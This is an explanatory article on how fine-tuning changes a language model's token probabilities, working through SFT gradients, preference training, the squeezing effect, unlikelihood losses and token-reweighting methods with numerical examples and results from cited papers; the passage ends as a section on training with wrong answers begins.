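# Fine-tuning language models on small labelled datasets: how examples push answers up or down, and why the effect is coarse

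## Pretrained models, labelled examples and the size of fine-tuning sets

Developers build a large language model in two stages. During pretraining, they train the model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of web pages, computer code and academic papers. During fine-tuning, they train it further on a much smaller set of examples they have chosen, usually prompts paired with answers or with judgements of answers. Fine-tuning turns a predictor of web text into an assistant that answers questions. Developers also use it to adjust single habits, such as the length of answers or the kinds of request the model declines. Behaviour generally changes in the intended direction, but the size of the change and its side effects are much harder to control.

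### From a prompt to the next token

A language model reads and produces tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of a hundred thousand entries or more. For any prompt, the network combines the tokens so far with its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that training sets, and puts out one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function by the name of softmax turns them into probabilities:

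$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$, $p_k$ is its probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the prompt is "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences" and, for simplicity, only three tokens can follow: "Explain" with a logit of 2, "People" with 1 and "The" with 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Probabilities always add up to one, so no token can gain probability unless others lose it. The program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation for the next token, until it draws a special token that marks the end.

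Pretraining raises the probability of whatever token came next in the training text, whether or not it would help a user, and a request on the web is often followed by another request. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) attributed some of the faults of GPT-3, the company's main language model at the time, to its training, which taught it to predict the next word of internet text rather than to do safely what a user asks. OpenAI showed that GPT-3 responded to the moon-landing prompt with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old" and then similar requests about relativity, the big bang and evolution. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at the company, described such output in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) as a guess at the pattern of a random web page. The guess is reasonable, because a page that contains one such line may well be a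 teacher's list of them.

Pretrained models of 2026 are less raw than GPT-3. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes pretraining on 20 trillion tokens, including synthetic text in the style of fine-tuning examples. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data are all public. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, these models were trained on 100 billion tokens that included instructions and worked reasoning, to prepare them for fine-tuning. A current pretrained model is therefore more likely than GPT-3 to answer the moon-landing prompt, and a count of its fine-tuning examples leaves out a lot of instruction-like text from earlier training.

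### Loss, gradient and learning step

Pretraining and the simplest kind of fine-tuning share the same arithmetic. It starts from the loss, a single number for how poorly the model's probabilities fit the training text. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer with tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token in the example, given the prompt and the earlier part of the answer. If the example answer to the moon-landing prompt begins with "People", and the model gave that token a probability of 0.24, the token adds 1.41 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9, it would add only 0.11. In fine-tuning, the sum usually includes only the answer tokens. *TUDUM* (2026), a project that trained a Qwen model to reason in Turkish, does this with a mask that multiplies each answer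 token's term by 1 and each prompt token's term by 0.

The gradient gives, for each number in the model, how fast the loss would change if that number changed slightly. For the logits it has a very short form, which Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, use to compare training methods:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - q_k$$

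The target $q_k$ is 1 for the token in the example and 0 for every other token. In the moon-landing case, the gradient is 0.67 for "Explain", −0.76 for "People" and 0.09 for "The". A positive gradient means that raising the logit would increase the loss, so training lowers the logits for "Explain" and "The" and raises the logit for "People". It lowers "The" even though an answer that opened with that word might have been just as good. Xie and colleagues object to standard fine-tuning because the target treats one wording as the only correct one, although most prompts allow many.

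The chain rule of calculus carries these values back from the logits to every weight in the network. A learning step then moves all the weights, written together as $\theta$, a short way against the gradient:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L$$

The learning rate $\eta$, which sets the length of each step, is tiny. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, an early model fine-tuned to follow instructions. For the demonstration stage of the largest version, with 175 billion weights, OpenAI set the rate at about five millionths, used eight examples per step and went through the set sixteen times, or about 25,000 steps. (The optimizer, Adam, also rescales the step for each weight.) Each step changes weights that the model uses for every other prompt too, so no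 step alters the answer to one prompt alone.

### Four kinds of label

A label is anything developers attach to an example to control whether training makes its answer more or less likely. An example might contain the harmless programming question "How do I kill a Python process?", which a badly tuned model may refuse to answer because of the word "kill".

A demonstration is a question paired with an answer to imitate, which here is a line with the right command. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains on demonstrations and raises the probability of every token in them, as in the moon-landing arithmetic.

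A verdict marks a single answer as good or bad. For example, the command gets a 1 and "I can't help with killing" gets a 0. Ettinger and colleagues use a program to give the verdicts when possible. For mathematics, a checker returns 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Verdicts like these are used in reinforcement learning, where the model writes several answers to a prompt, each gets a mark, and training makes some of them more likely and others less likely.

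A preference pair is two answers to the same question with one marked as better, such as the command over the refusal. The better answer may still be a bad one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on such pairs by raising the probability of the better answer relative to the other. Ouyang and colleagues instead had contractors rank four to nine answers to each prompt, then used the rankings to train a second network, called a reward model, which gives any answer a single score.

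That number is a score, and a judge can also give a score directly. A command on its own might get 0.7, and a command with a warning about unsaved work 0.9. For open-ended chat, Ettinger and colleagues have another language model grade each answer between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning uses scores as well as verdicts.

In the Olmo 3 recipe, the answers that the model writes to the same prompt form a group, and the push on each answer is proportional to its score minus the group's average. So training pushes up even a high-scoring answer only if its score is above that average. If four answers score 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, the average is 0.6, so training pushes the best one up, pushes the worst one down equally hard and leaves the middle two alone. In a group with an average of 0.4, training would push up an answer that scored 0.6. If all the answers in a group have the same score, there is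 no push, and Ettinger and colleagues drop such groups from training.

These pushes are usually called "reward" when they raise an answer's probability and "punishment" when they lower it. The training program updates the model's weights after the answer is complete, and the score is a factor in that update. Using these terms doesn't imply that the model feels pleasure or pain.

People supplied most of the judgements in 2022. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another on only 72.6% of comparisons, so even careful human labels were noisy. No one compared the answers in the pairs used to train the reasoning version of Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred answer from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a model about a fiftieth of its size, assuming the larger model's answer would be better. Their results also show that the kind of label can matter more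 than the text. An early 7-billion-weight version averaged 70.3 over ten tests. Training it on the preferred answers as demonstrations lowered the average to 64.5, while training it instead on the same answers paired with the rejected ones raised the average to 72.9.

### How many examples developers use

Published fine-tuning recipes differ in size by a factor of more than a hundred. The table compares InstructGPT, two versions of Olmo 3, and a November 2026 model small enough to run on a user's device (*MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report*, 2026). A dash means the recipe lacks that stage.

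| Model | Source | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Prompts for scored answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Ouyang and colleagues | 12,725 | 33,207 prompts, 4 to 9 ranked answers each | 31,144 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B (2025) | Ettinger and colleagues | 2,268,468 | 200,000 pairs | 104,869 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct (2025) | Ettinger and colleagues | 2,152,112 | 259,922 pairs | 171,950 |
| MNN-Pocket-0.3B (2026) | *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* | about 3,160,000 | – | – |

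Fine-tuning sets currently in use can thus contain several million demonstrations even for small models, but some are far smaller. *TUDUM* used 15,991 demonstrations to change the language a model reasons in, and *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a research experiment, used 200,000 conversations.

The totals can overstate or understate the amount of data. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) reuses the Olmo 3 Instruct demonstrations but discards nearly a tenth of them because the conversation is missing or contains an empty turn. In the Think set, 752,997 examples are mathematics with prompts repeated sixteenfold, so they cover only about 47,000 different problems. InstructGPT's comparison set has 33,207 prompts, but each has four to nine ranked answers, which make 6 to 36 pairs. The set therefore contains between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, less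 any ties. The pairs from one prompt overlap heavily, and when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted (it fitted the training comparisons at the expense of new ones) within a single pass.

For any one behaviour, the relevant number is how many examples in the set bear on it. The three safety sources in the Olmo 3 Instruct demonstrations cover harmful requests and attempts to trick the model into complying. Together they contain 110,295 examples, or 5% of the total. The Think set has 290 examples about the model's own identity.

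### One part in a hundred thousand

These fine-tuning sets are all small compared with pretraining data. A set of 300,000 examples contains 150 million tokens if each example has 500, which is a fair guess because the demonstrations for MNN-Pocket average about 580. Pretraining runs now reach 15 trillion tokens, the total that Ettinger and colleagues list for two other open model families, Apertus and K2 V2. The fine-tuning set is then 1/100,000 the size of the pretraining data.

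The largest recipes are well above that ratio. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts all of Olmo 3's training after the pretrained model at 45 billion tokens, against 5.93 trillion in the main pretraining stage, or about 0.8%. For SmolLM3, another small open model, the share is about 0.5%. InstructGPT's set of demonstrated answers was far smaller. The answers averaged 38 tokens for prompts that contractors wrote and 88 for prompts from customers. All of them together, including those that OpenAI held back for testing, total roughly 620,000 tokens, about the length of five novels.

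Yet the change was large. After all three stages of training, Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. A bigger training set did not guarantee a bigger effect. The researchers also trained two versions of GPT-3 on about a million examples each from public collections of language tasks, and both did slightly worse on customers' prompts than the version trained on 12,725 demonstrations. Other studies have used even fewer examples. An earlier OpenAI study used fewer than 100, and a study known as LIMA used 1,000. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still presents LIMA's result as a principle.

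The effects of fine-tuning were less precise than these figures suggest. InstructGPT followed some instructions in languages other than English and answered questions about code, although both were very rare in its fine-tuning data. Ouyang and colleagues also foresaw that a model trained to refuse some requests might go on to refuse innocuous ones. In the mixing experiments for Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues started with a base set of 100,000 examples and added up to 100,000 more that teach a model to follow precise instructions. The score on a test of that skill rose from 35.7 to 70.4, and a score for general knowledge rose by twelve points, but one for writing code fell by ten. In a separate trial with preference pairs, a larger share of coding prompts made the model worse at coding.

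How can so small a set change so much, and how precisely does it do so?

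## What a rewarded answer does to token probabilities

A demonstration acts on a model one token at a time, and the push on each logit depends only on the probabilities the model gave beforehand. The sizes of these pushes help explain why a few thousand examples can change a model so much and why the change is hard to target.

### The push on each token

The gradient formula from the previous section, probability minus target, follows from the softmax. For a single example token $y$, the loss splits into two terms:

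$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The first term contains only the logit of the example token, and its derivative is −1. The second contains every logit. Its derivative with respect to $z_k$ is $e^{z_k}$ divided by the sum of all the exponentials, which is the probability $p_k$ again. Training moves against the gradient, so the signs flip, and the push on each logit is

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = \begin{cases} 1 - p_k & \text{for the example token} \\ -p_k & \text{for every other token} \end{cases}$$

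In this example, the developers want the model to decline a request, and only four tokens can open the answer. "Sure" has a probability of 0.70, "I" has 0.20, "It" has 0.08 and "No" has 0.02. The demonstration is a refusal that starts with "I", such as "I can't help with that", so training rewards "I". The table shows how the probabilities change over two unit steps, each of which adds the whole push to the logits.

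| First token | Before | First push | After one step | Second push | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.70 | −0.70 | 0.39 | −0.39 | 0.22 |
| "I" | 0.20 | +0.80 | 0.50 | +0.50 | 0.69 |
| "It" | 0.080 | −0.08 | 0.083 | −0.08 | 0.064 |
| "No" | 0.020 | −0.02 | 0.022 | −0.02 | 0.018 |

Most of the downward push falls on "Sure", because it was the most likely alternative to "I". Training also lowers the logits of "It" and "No", but their probabilities rise slightly in the first step because "Sure" falls much further and they gain some of the probability it loses. Both become less likely in the second step. By then the push on "I" has shrunk from 0.80 to 0.50, and it keeps shrinking towards zero as "I" becomes certain. Real training steps are far smaller than these, so the same change takes many of them.

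### Correct openings, and no loss on the prompt

During training, the model receives the prompt and the whole example answer at once, and a mask stops each prediction from using later tokens. As Ren (2025) explains in the doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, each prediction therefore depends on the earlier tokens in the dataset, not on tokens the model has generated itself, as it would in use. Practitioners call this teacher forcing.

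In training, the model predicts each token of the example answer from the correct tokens before it, rather than from tokens it drew itself. The loss uses these predictions because their probabilities multiply to give the probability of the whole answer. The rest of the example would also make little sense after a different opening. Suppose the example is a refusal whose second word is "can't". If the model drew "Sure" as the first word and training then rewarded "can't", the model would be learning to write "Sure can't". And since all the correct tokens are known in advance, one pass through the network gives the predictions for every position.

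Teacher forcing also affects which tokens get the largest push. After "I", a model may already give "can't" a probability of 0.9, so the push on "can't" is only 0.1. Most of the push from a short refusal is therefore on the token that separates declining from complying. Because the demonstration never contains the opening "Sure", it has no direct effect on what the model writes after that word.

In *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) compute the loss only on the answer, as is usual. If the loss included prompt tokens, each would get a push of one minus its probability, and the model would learn to write users' requests, which in a set of refusals are the harmful ones. Prompts can also be much longer than answers. With a prompt of 500 tokens and a refusal of 20, 96% of the terms in the loss would concern the prompt. The prompt still matters as input, because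 every push on the answer depends on the model's probabilities after reading it.

### How one example reaches other answers

Because every prompt runs through the same weights, a learning step on one example also changes the logits for others. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split this effect into three factors. Let $x_u$ be the prompt in the training example, $y_u$ its answer and $x_o$ some other prompt. Taking a single token as the answer, one learning step at rate $\eta$ changes the log-probabilities at $x_o$ by

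$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x_o) \approx -\eta \; A(x_o)\, K(x_o, x_u)\, G(x_u, y_u)$$

where $\pi$ stands for the model's probabilities. The formula is easiest to follow from right to left.

$G$ is the gradient from the start of this section. It is the error, or the gap between the model's probabilities and the example. The pushes are the entries of $-G$, such as +0.80 for "I" and −0.70 for "Sure".

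$K$ is the similarity between the two cases as this particular model treats them. It is the product of two sets of derivatives,

$$K(x_o, x_u) = \nabla_\theta z(x_o)\, \nabla_\theta z(x_u)^{\top}$$

which record how each weight affects each logit at the two prompts. If the same weights drive the logits at both prompts in the same way, $K$ is large and the push carries over. If different weights are at work, it is close to zero and almost nothing happens. $K$ has one entry for every pair of tokens, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 it has ten billion entries.

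The matrix $A = I - \mathbf{1}\pi^{\top}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, turns changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities by subtracting the probability-weighted average push from each token's push. In the first step of the four-token example, this average is −0.34. The token "It" gained probability because its push of −0.08 is above the average.

Suppose the refusal example also affects the harmless question "How do I kill a Python process?", which is not in the training data, and that $K$ halves every push. The model opens its answer with "Sure" 90% of the time, "I" 5%, "It" 4% and "No" 1%. The resulting pushes are +0.40 for "I" and −0.35 for "Sure", with tiny ones for the others. After one unit step, the probability of "I", and so of a refusal, doubles to 10%.

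Ren and Sutherland first illustrate the formula with handwritten digits. Training a small image network to label one picture as a 4 also raises the probability it assigns to 4 for similar-looking pictures of a 9, but hardly affects its predictions for pictures of very different digits. Language is more complicated because the input for each token is the prompt plus the answer so far. The similarity therefore depends on the answers as well as the prompts, and the effects of all the tokens in the example answer add up. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which studies over-refusal (declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one), avoids much of this complication by applying the formula only to the first token, as in the example here.

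### Answers that rise and then fall

The formula covers a single small step, and fine-tuning takes thousands. To see how the effects build up, Ren and Sutherland took two public collections in which each prompt has a preferred and a less preferred answer, and drew 5,000 training examples at random from each collection. They fine-tuned six models with between 410 million and 2.8 billion weights on only the preferred answers, for several passes through the data. For 500 of the training prompts, they also prepared a range of other answers and measured every 25 steps how likely the model was to give each one.

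The trained answers became more likely throughout. In one run, their average log-probability rose from −130 to −90. For a 100-token answer, that would make each token about 50% more likely on average.

Many answers that the model had never trained on also became slightly more likely at first, then declined. They included ChatGPT's rewordings of the preferred answer, the less preferred answer to the same question, good answers from the test set, and even an unrelated English sentence. Ren and Sutherland attribute this to two opposing effects. Similarity to the trained answer raises the probability of these answers, while the trained answer's growing probability leaves less for everything else. As the model learns the example, its error shrinks and the first effect weakens, until the second outweighs it. A developer who stops training early may therefore have raised the probability of some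 less preferred answers along with the preferred ones. Ren's thesis connects this to the common finding that SFT alone is not enough to align a model.

The probabilities of random strings of words and scrambled versions of the preferred answer fell from the beginning. That supports the explanation, because ungrammatical text should have little similarity to the trained answer, so training should only push its probability down. It also makes normalisation alone an unlikely cause of the early rise, although "It" and "No" in the four-token example show that normalisation can temporarily raise the probability of a token other than the rewarded one. Ren also compares good answers to other prompts with random English sentences. The good answers should resemble the trained answer more, and in most of the models their probabilities did start to fall later than those of the random sentences.

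The evidence has limits. Ren chose and ranked the probe answers using rough measures, such as similarity in meaning and the number of edits separating two texts. These may not match similarity inside the network. The trends were consistent across the models, but the largest had under 3 billion weights, far fewer than the models companies now fine-tune.

Given question A, the model also became steadily more likely to produce the example answer to question B, another question in the training set. This probability rose more slowly than that of the right answer and did not later decline. It rose because the answer to B resembles the trained answer to A, and because the model was also training on it directly as the answer to B. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain some made-up answers, in which a model takes a phrase or fact from one context and uses it in another. Ren's example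 is a model that writes Python code with a function called "fscore", which doesn't exist in the library being used. The name may have come from forum posts that used it loosely.

This is a hypothesis about only one type of false answer. The probabilities in the experiment show a growing tendency to mix up answers, but not how often the models did so. The Python example also involves text from pretraining, while the experiment involved answers from fine-tuning.

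### Why surprising tokens get the strongest push

The push on the example token is one minus its probability, so it is largest for low-probability tokens. If the demonstration in the four-token example had begun with "Sure", the push on that token would have been 0.30. If it had begun with "No", the push would have been 0.98, and one step would have raised the probability of "No" from 0.02 to 0.08.

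Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, measured how far surprising words spread to other contexts after training. They had a language model write 1,320 short texts, each containing one of twelve keywords such as "vermilion", "haggis" or "electrician". They then trained on one text at a time by adding it to 20 to 40 consecutive batches of ordinary training data. After training on a text that connected joy with the colour vermilion, a model generated the claim that polluted water is often a muddy brown but can also be vermilion. It also used the word for sand and human skin. Words spread mostly within a theme, so a new colour word appeared in sentences about colours and much less in sentences about countries or jobs.

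Of eight measurements made before training, the keyword's probability in its text best predicted this spread. Keywords with a probability below about one in a thousand spread to unrelated sentences, while more probable ones hardly did. The pattern held in the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama model families. In a test on PaLM 2, it was already visible after the model had trained on a text three times, 20 steps apart.

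The size of a single push can't explain the threshold, because it is 0.99 for a token with a probability of one in a hundred and 0.99999 for one in a hundred thousand, which is nearly the same. But the less likely token's probability has further to rise, so it receives more of these nearly full-strength pushes on the way. Sun and colleagues tested whether the spread grew in step with the model's learning of the text itself. It did in PaLM 2 but not in Gemma or Llama, and they say they don't yet understand the mechanism.

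They did show that the surprise is part of the cause. When they added intermediate phrases leading up to the keyword in the texts that had spread most, the keyword became less surprising and the spread fell by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in the other two models. The models still learned the original texts. Discarding the largest 8% of the weight changes worked better in PaLM 2, reducing the spread by 96% while leaving the learning of the text largely intact. At least some of the spillover from an example can therefore be avoided while the model still learns what the example was meant to teach.

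### Changing the strength of the push

A token can be surprising because the model has something to learn, or because the example is odd. Li, He and colleagues point out that standard SFT treats the two cases alike and pushes hardest where the examples are least certain to be right. A token can also have a low probability only because another word would have done just as well. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (Yu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "essentially" where "basically" would also fit.

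In 2025 and 2026 researchers proposed a series of changed objectives that weaken the push on unlikely tokens. An influential one came from Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, who compared SFT with reinforcement learning. Suppose that a reinforcement learning program gave a reward of 1 for opening with "No" and 0 for anything else. The model would draw "No" only 2% of the time, so the average push on it would be 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.02. SFT applies the full 0.98 every time it shows the example. In effect it multiplies the reward by one over the token's probability, here by 50. Wu and colleagues cancel this factor by multiplying each token's loss by its probability, which they treat as a constant when they calculate the gradient. The push becomes

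$$p_y\,(1 - p_y)$$

which is greatest for a token at 0.5 and tiny for one that the model considered very unlikely.

The change takes one line of code. Wu and colleagues tested it by training a small Qwen model specialised in mathematics on 100,000 worked solutions. Before fine-tuning, the model averaged 15.9 across five tests. Standard SFT raised this to 18.0, and the changed version raised it to 31.6. On a set of olympiad problems, standard SFT lowered the score from 15.9 to 12.6, while the changed version raised it to 27.1. The method reverses focal loss, an older idea from image recognition that gives extra weight to examples a network finds hard. Wu and colleagues argue that models used to learn too little from their data but now tend to memorise too much of it.

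But those results come from a subject that the model already handled well. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same weighting on tasks that varied in familiarity, measured roughly by the average probability a model gave to the tokens of the training answers before fine-tuning. The third task in the table is to read words drawn as large letters made of ordinary characters. The scores are average accuracies in per cent for the first two tasks and the share of exactly correct answers for the third.

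| Task | Average probability beforehand | Model | Standard SFT | Weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.81 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medicine | about 0.50 | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Letter puzzles | about 0.01 | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.2 | 0.0 |

The weighting greatly improves results in mathematics, makes little difference in medicine, and stops the model from learning the puzzles at all. Three other models hardly learned the puzzles with either method, getting at most 1.3% correct after standard SFT and none with the weighting. The formula explains this failure. For a token with a probability of 0.01, the weighting reduces the push from 0.99 to 0.0099, so a token that starts out unlikely stays unlikely.

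Further tests fit the same pattern. In mathematics, most of the harm from standard SFT came from the least likely tenth of the tokens, and training on only the most likely tenth gave the best results. Standard SFT did better than the weighted version for languages with little training data. In general instruction following, standard SFT did better in models with 3 billion parameters, but the weighted version did better in those with 14 billion.

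None of these comparisons was designed to change how often a model refuses, so applying them to refusals is an inference. Teaching a model a habit it lacks resembles the puzzle experiment, because the tokens that matter are the unlikely ones. In the four-token example, the weighting would cut the push on "I" from 0.80 to 0.16. It would protect the model from oddities in the demonstrations but also slow the change the developer wants.

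Some newer methods are designed to distinguish the two kinds of surprise. *PriFT* (2026) separates methods based on the probability of the example token from those based on the model's uncertainty, meaning how widely it spreads probability over the vocabulary. Yu and colleagues use both. They give an unlikely token more weight where the model was confident of something else, and less where many words would have fitted. In a test with deliberately inserted noise, ranking tokens by uncertainty alone placed 55% of the noise tokens in the top tenth for importance, compared with 40% for probability alone and 26% for the combination.

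Xie and colleagues object that a smaller weight only weakens the training signal. If the model lacks some piece of knowledge, it gets a weak push towards the example token and no information about which other tokens might be right. Their method keeps the weight but adds the probabilities of a second model acting as teacher, so that plausible alternatives gain probability as well. It did better than the methods they compared it with in all ten combinations of model and dataset they tried.

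None of the weights can be negative, so they never directly push the example token down. Li, He and colleagues therefore make their correction after training. They run ordinary SFT, freeze the result, and learn factors that scale the changes SFT made in different parts of the network. A factor between 0 and 1 weakens the change, one above 1 amplifies it, and a negative one reverses it. On mathematics tests, this beat the method of Wu and colleagues by 1.9 to 6.1 points in three Qwen models. They choose the factors to make the model more certain of its predictions, without using the right answers. This helps where the model already favours the right answer, but in the simple two-answer case they analyse, a model that favours the wrong answer becomes more certain of it.

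## What a punished answer does to token probabilities

Punishing an answer lowers the probability of its tokens but, unlike a demonstration, doesn't show the model what to write instead. Most of the lost probability goes to tokens that were already likely, whether or not the developer wants them.

### The same push with its sign reversed

The simplest punishment takes the SFT loss and moves the weights the other way, so that the loss on the answer rises. Researchers call this a negative gradient. Every push keeps its size and changes its sign:

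$$\text{push on } z_k = \begin{cases} -(1 - p_k) & \text{for the punished token} \\ +p_k & \text{for every other token} \end{cases}$$

The table applies one unit step of this push to the four-token example, in which the developers want the model to decline a request.

| First token | Before | After punishing "Sure" | After punishing "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| "I" | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
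| "It" | 0.080 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| "No" | 0.020 | 0.023 | 0.004 |

Punishing "Sure" does roughly what the developers want. The probability of "Sure" falls by ten percentage points, and eight of those go to "I", which opens a refusal. But "I" gains the most only because it was already the second most likely opening. If "Of course" had been second, the same step would mainly have taught the model to comply in different words.

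Suppose that "No" opens a curt refusal, and that the developers punish it because they want the model to refuse more politely. "No" had only two percentage points to lose, but "Sure" gains almost eleven, and the other nine come from "I" and "It". The model instead refuses less often, as the chance of any refusal, polite or curt, falls from 22% to 14%.

A negative gradient also has no natural stopping point. The push from a demonstration shrinks as the rewarded token becomes certain. But if a program keeps punishing the same stored answer, the push against "Sure" grows from −0.30 to −0.40 after the first step and nears −1 as the token's probability approaches zero.

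### The squeezing effect

When training punishes an unlikely answer, the answer that was already most likely gains probability, and much of that probability comes from answers that training did not punish. Ren and Sutherland named this the squeezing effect.

The rule from the previous section, that a token gains probability if its push is above the weighted average, shows when this happens. If training punishes token $y$ with a small step, another token $k$ gains only if

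$$p_k > \sum_j p_j^2 - p_y$$

In the example, the sum of the squared probabilities is 0.54. Punishing "No" raises only the tokens with a probability above 0.52, and "Sure" is the only one. Punishing "Sure" puts this threshold below zero, so every other token gains. Even punishing "I", which has a probability of 0.20, sets the threshold at 0.34, so "It" and "No" also fall.

Only some effects of punishing an answer are guaranteed. Ren and Sutherland analysed a simple softmax classifier in which training changes only the last layer. They proved that the punished option always loses probability and that the most likely of the other options always gains. They also proved that if all the options start out equally likely, the unpunished ones gain equally.

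The other effects are tendencies. Less likely options usually fall, and they usually fall further when the punished option was itself unlikely or when the learning rate is high. In the table, however, "No" gained slightly when "Sure" was punished, although "No" was the least likely token. Ren and Sutherland argue that when one option holds nearly all the probability, every other option falls, but their argument relies on an approximation.

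They illustrated the difference with a classifier that had 50 options and gave high probability only to numbers 5 to 11. Punishing the most likely option, number 11, moved probability to 6, 9 and 10 and hardly changed the rest. Punishing number 42, which had a probability of about one in 100,000, made number 11 more likely and all the others less likely, including 6, 9 and 10. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduced the effect in a similar model, which confirms that it doesn't require a deep network or language. The paper proposes a gate that shrinks the push when the punished answer is already very unlikely.

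For language models, the evidence comes from training on preference pairs, where one answer in each pair is punished. In most such datasets, people or other models wrote the answers beforehand, so the training is off-policy and the model being trained may give both answers low probability. Ren and Sutherland found that both answers lost probability during this training, as did nearly every other answer they measured. To find where the probability had gone, they took the model's most likely token at each position of the preferred answer. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data, faster than that of rewarded answers rose during SFT of the same models. The most likely tokens don't necessarily make a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that the growing concentration of probability on them could explain why models sometimes repeat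 phrases after such training.

"Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning" tested this explanation by making the punished answers likelier in advance. A small Qwen model with 1.8 billion weights went through SFT on both answers in each pair, including the one that would later be punished. Before preference training, two older chatbots used as judges preferred this model's answers to those of a model given ordinary SFT only 47% of the time. After four passes of preference training on both models, one judge preferred the changed model in 69% of comparisons and the other in 60%. The likeliest tokens had also gained less probability than in the ordinary model. This is fairly direct evidence that squeezing does harm, though it comes from one small model and 5,000 training pairs.

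### Unlikelihood training

An older form of punishment avoids pushing hard on unlikely tokens. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) introduced it to stop models from repeating themselves. In place of a reversed SFT loss, it has a loss of its own:

$$L = -\log(1 - p_y)$$

The penalty is close to zero when the unwanted token is unlikely and grows without limit as its probability approaches 1. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) explains that the unwanted tokens at each position can be all the earlier tokens in the text except the correct next one. In another version, the model continues a text by itself, and training punishes the tokens that belong to a repeated phrase. Those updates alternate with ordinary training on real text, so the model still gets examples of what to write.

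The push on the punished token is $-p_y$, and on any other token it is $p_y p_k / (1 - p_y)$. Punishing "No" this way would hardly change the probabilities, with "Sure" rising only from 0.700 to 0.703. Punishing "Sure" would lower it to 0.44 in one unit step and raise "I" to 0.41.

The method has the opposite weakness, because it pushes hardest on the tokens to which the model gives the highest probability. That is fine for a list of unwanted words, but a bad answer consists mostly of ordinary text. A wrong solution to an equation has full stops, spaces and the word "the" in the right places, often with probabilities near 1. If training punishes every token in the solution, these tokens get the largest pushes. Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026) warn in *Negative Self-Distillation* that this can destabilise training and damage the model's basic command of language.

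Their method tries to find the tokens that carry the mistake. The model first solves a problem, then writes an instruction that would make someone solve it badly, such as to reason carelessly. Two frozen copies of the model score each token of the solution, one with the bad instruction and one without it. The gate is the difference between the two probabilities, or zero if the instruction made the token less likely:

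$$G_t = \max(0,\; p_{\text{bad}} - p_{\text{normal}})$$

A full stop is about equally likely either way, so it gets little or no punishment. The probability of a premature "therefore" might rise from 0.3 to 0.6, which gives it a gate of 0.3. Pei and colleagues also replace the unlikelihood loss with $G_t / (2 - p_y)$, which can't exceed the gate's value, and add a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

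The table compares the pushes on a punished token under the three losses. The figures for the bounded loss use a gate of 1, the largest possible.

| Probability of the punished token | Reversed SFT | Unlikelihood | Bounded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.98 | −0.02 | −0.005 |
| 0.70 | −0.30 | −0.70 | −0.12 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | −0.99 | −0.01 |

The bounded loss has almost no effect on tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, and its effect is strongest at a probability of two thirds. Pei and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models this way on mathematics problems, without giving them the right answers. The average score over seven tests rose by 2.3 points for the model with 1.7 billion weights, 7.5 for the one with 4 billion and 6.0 for the one with 8 billion. The researchers suggest that the smallest model gained least because the bad instructions it wrote for itself were of lower quality.

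### Training on wrong answers only

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) found in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* that training a model only on punished answers can work very well in mathematics. This is surprising because punishing an answer doesn't show the model what to say instead.

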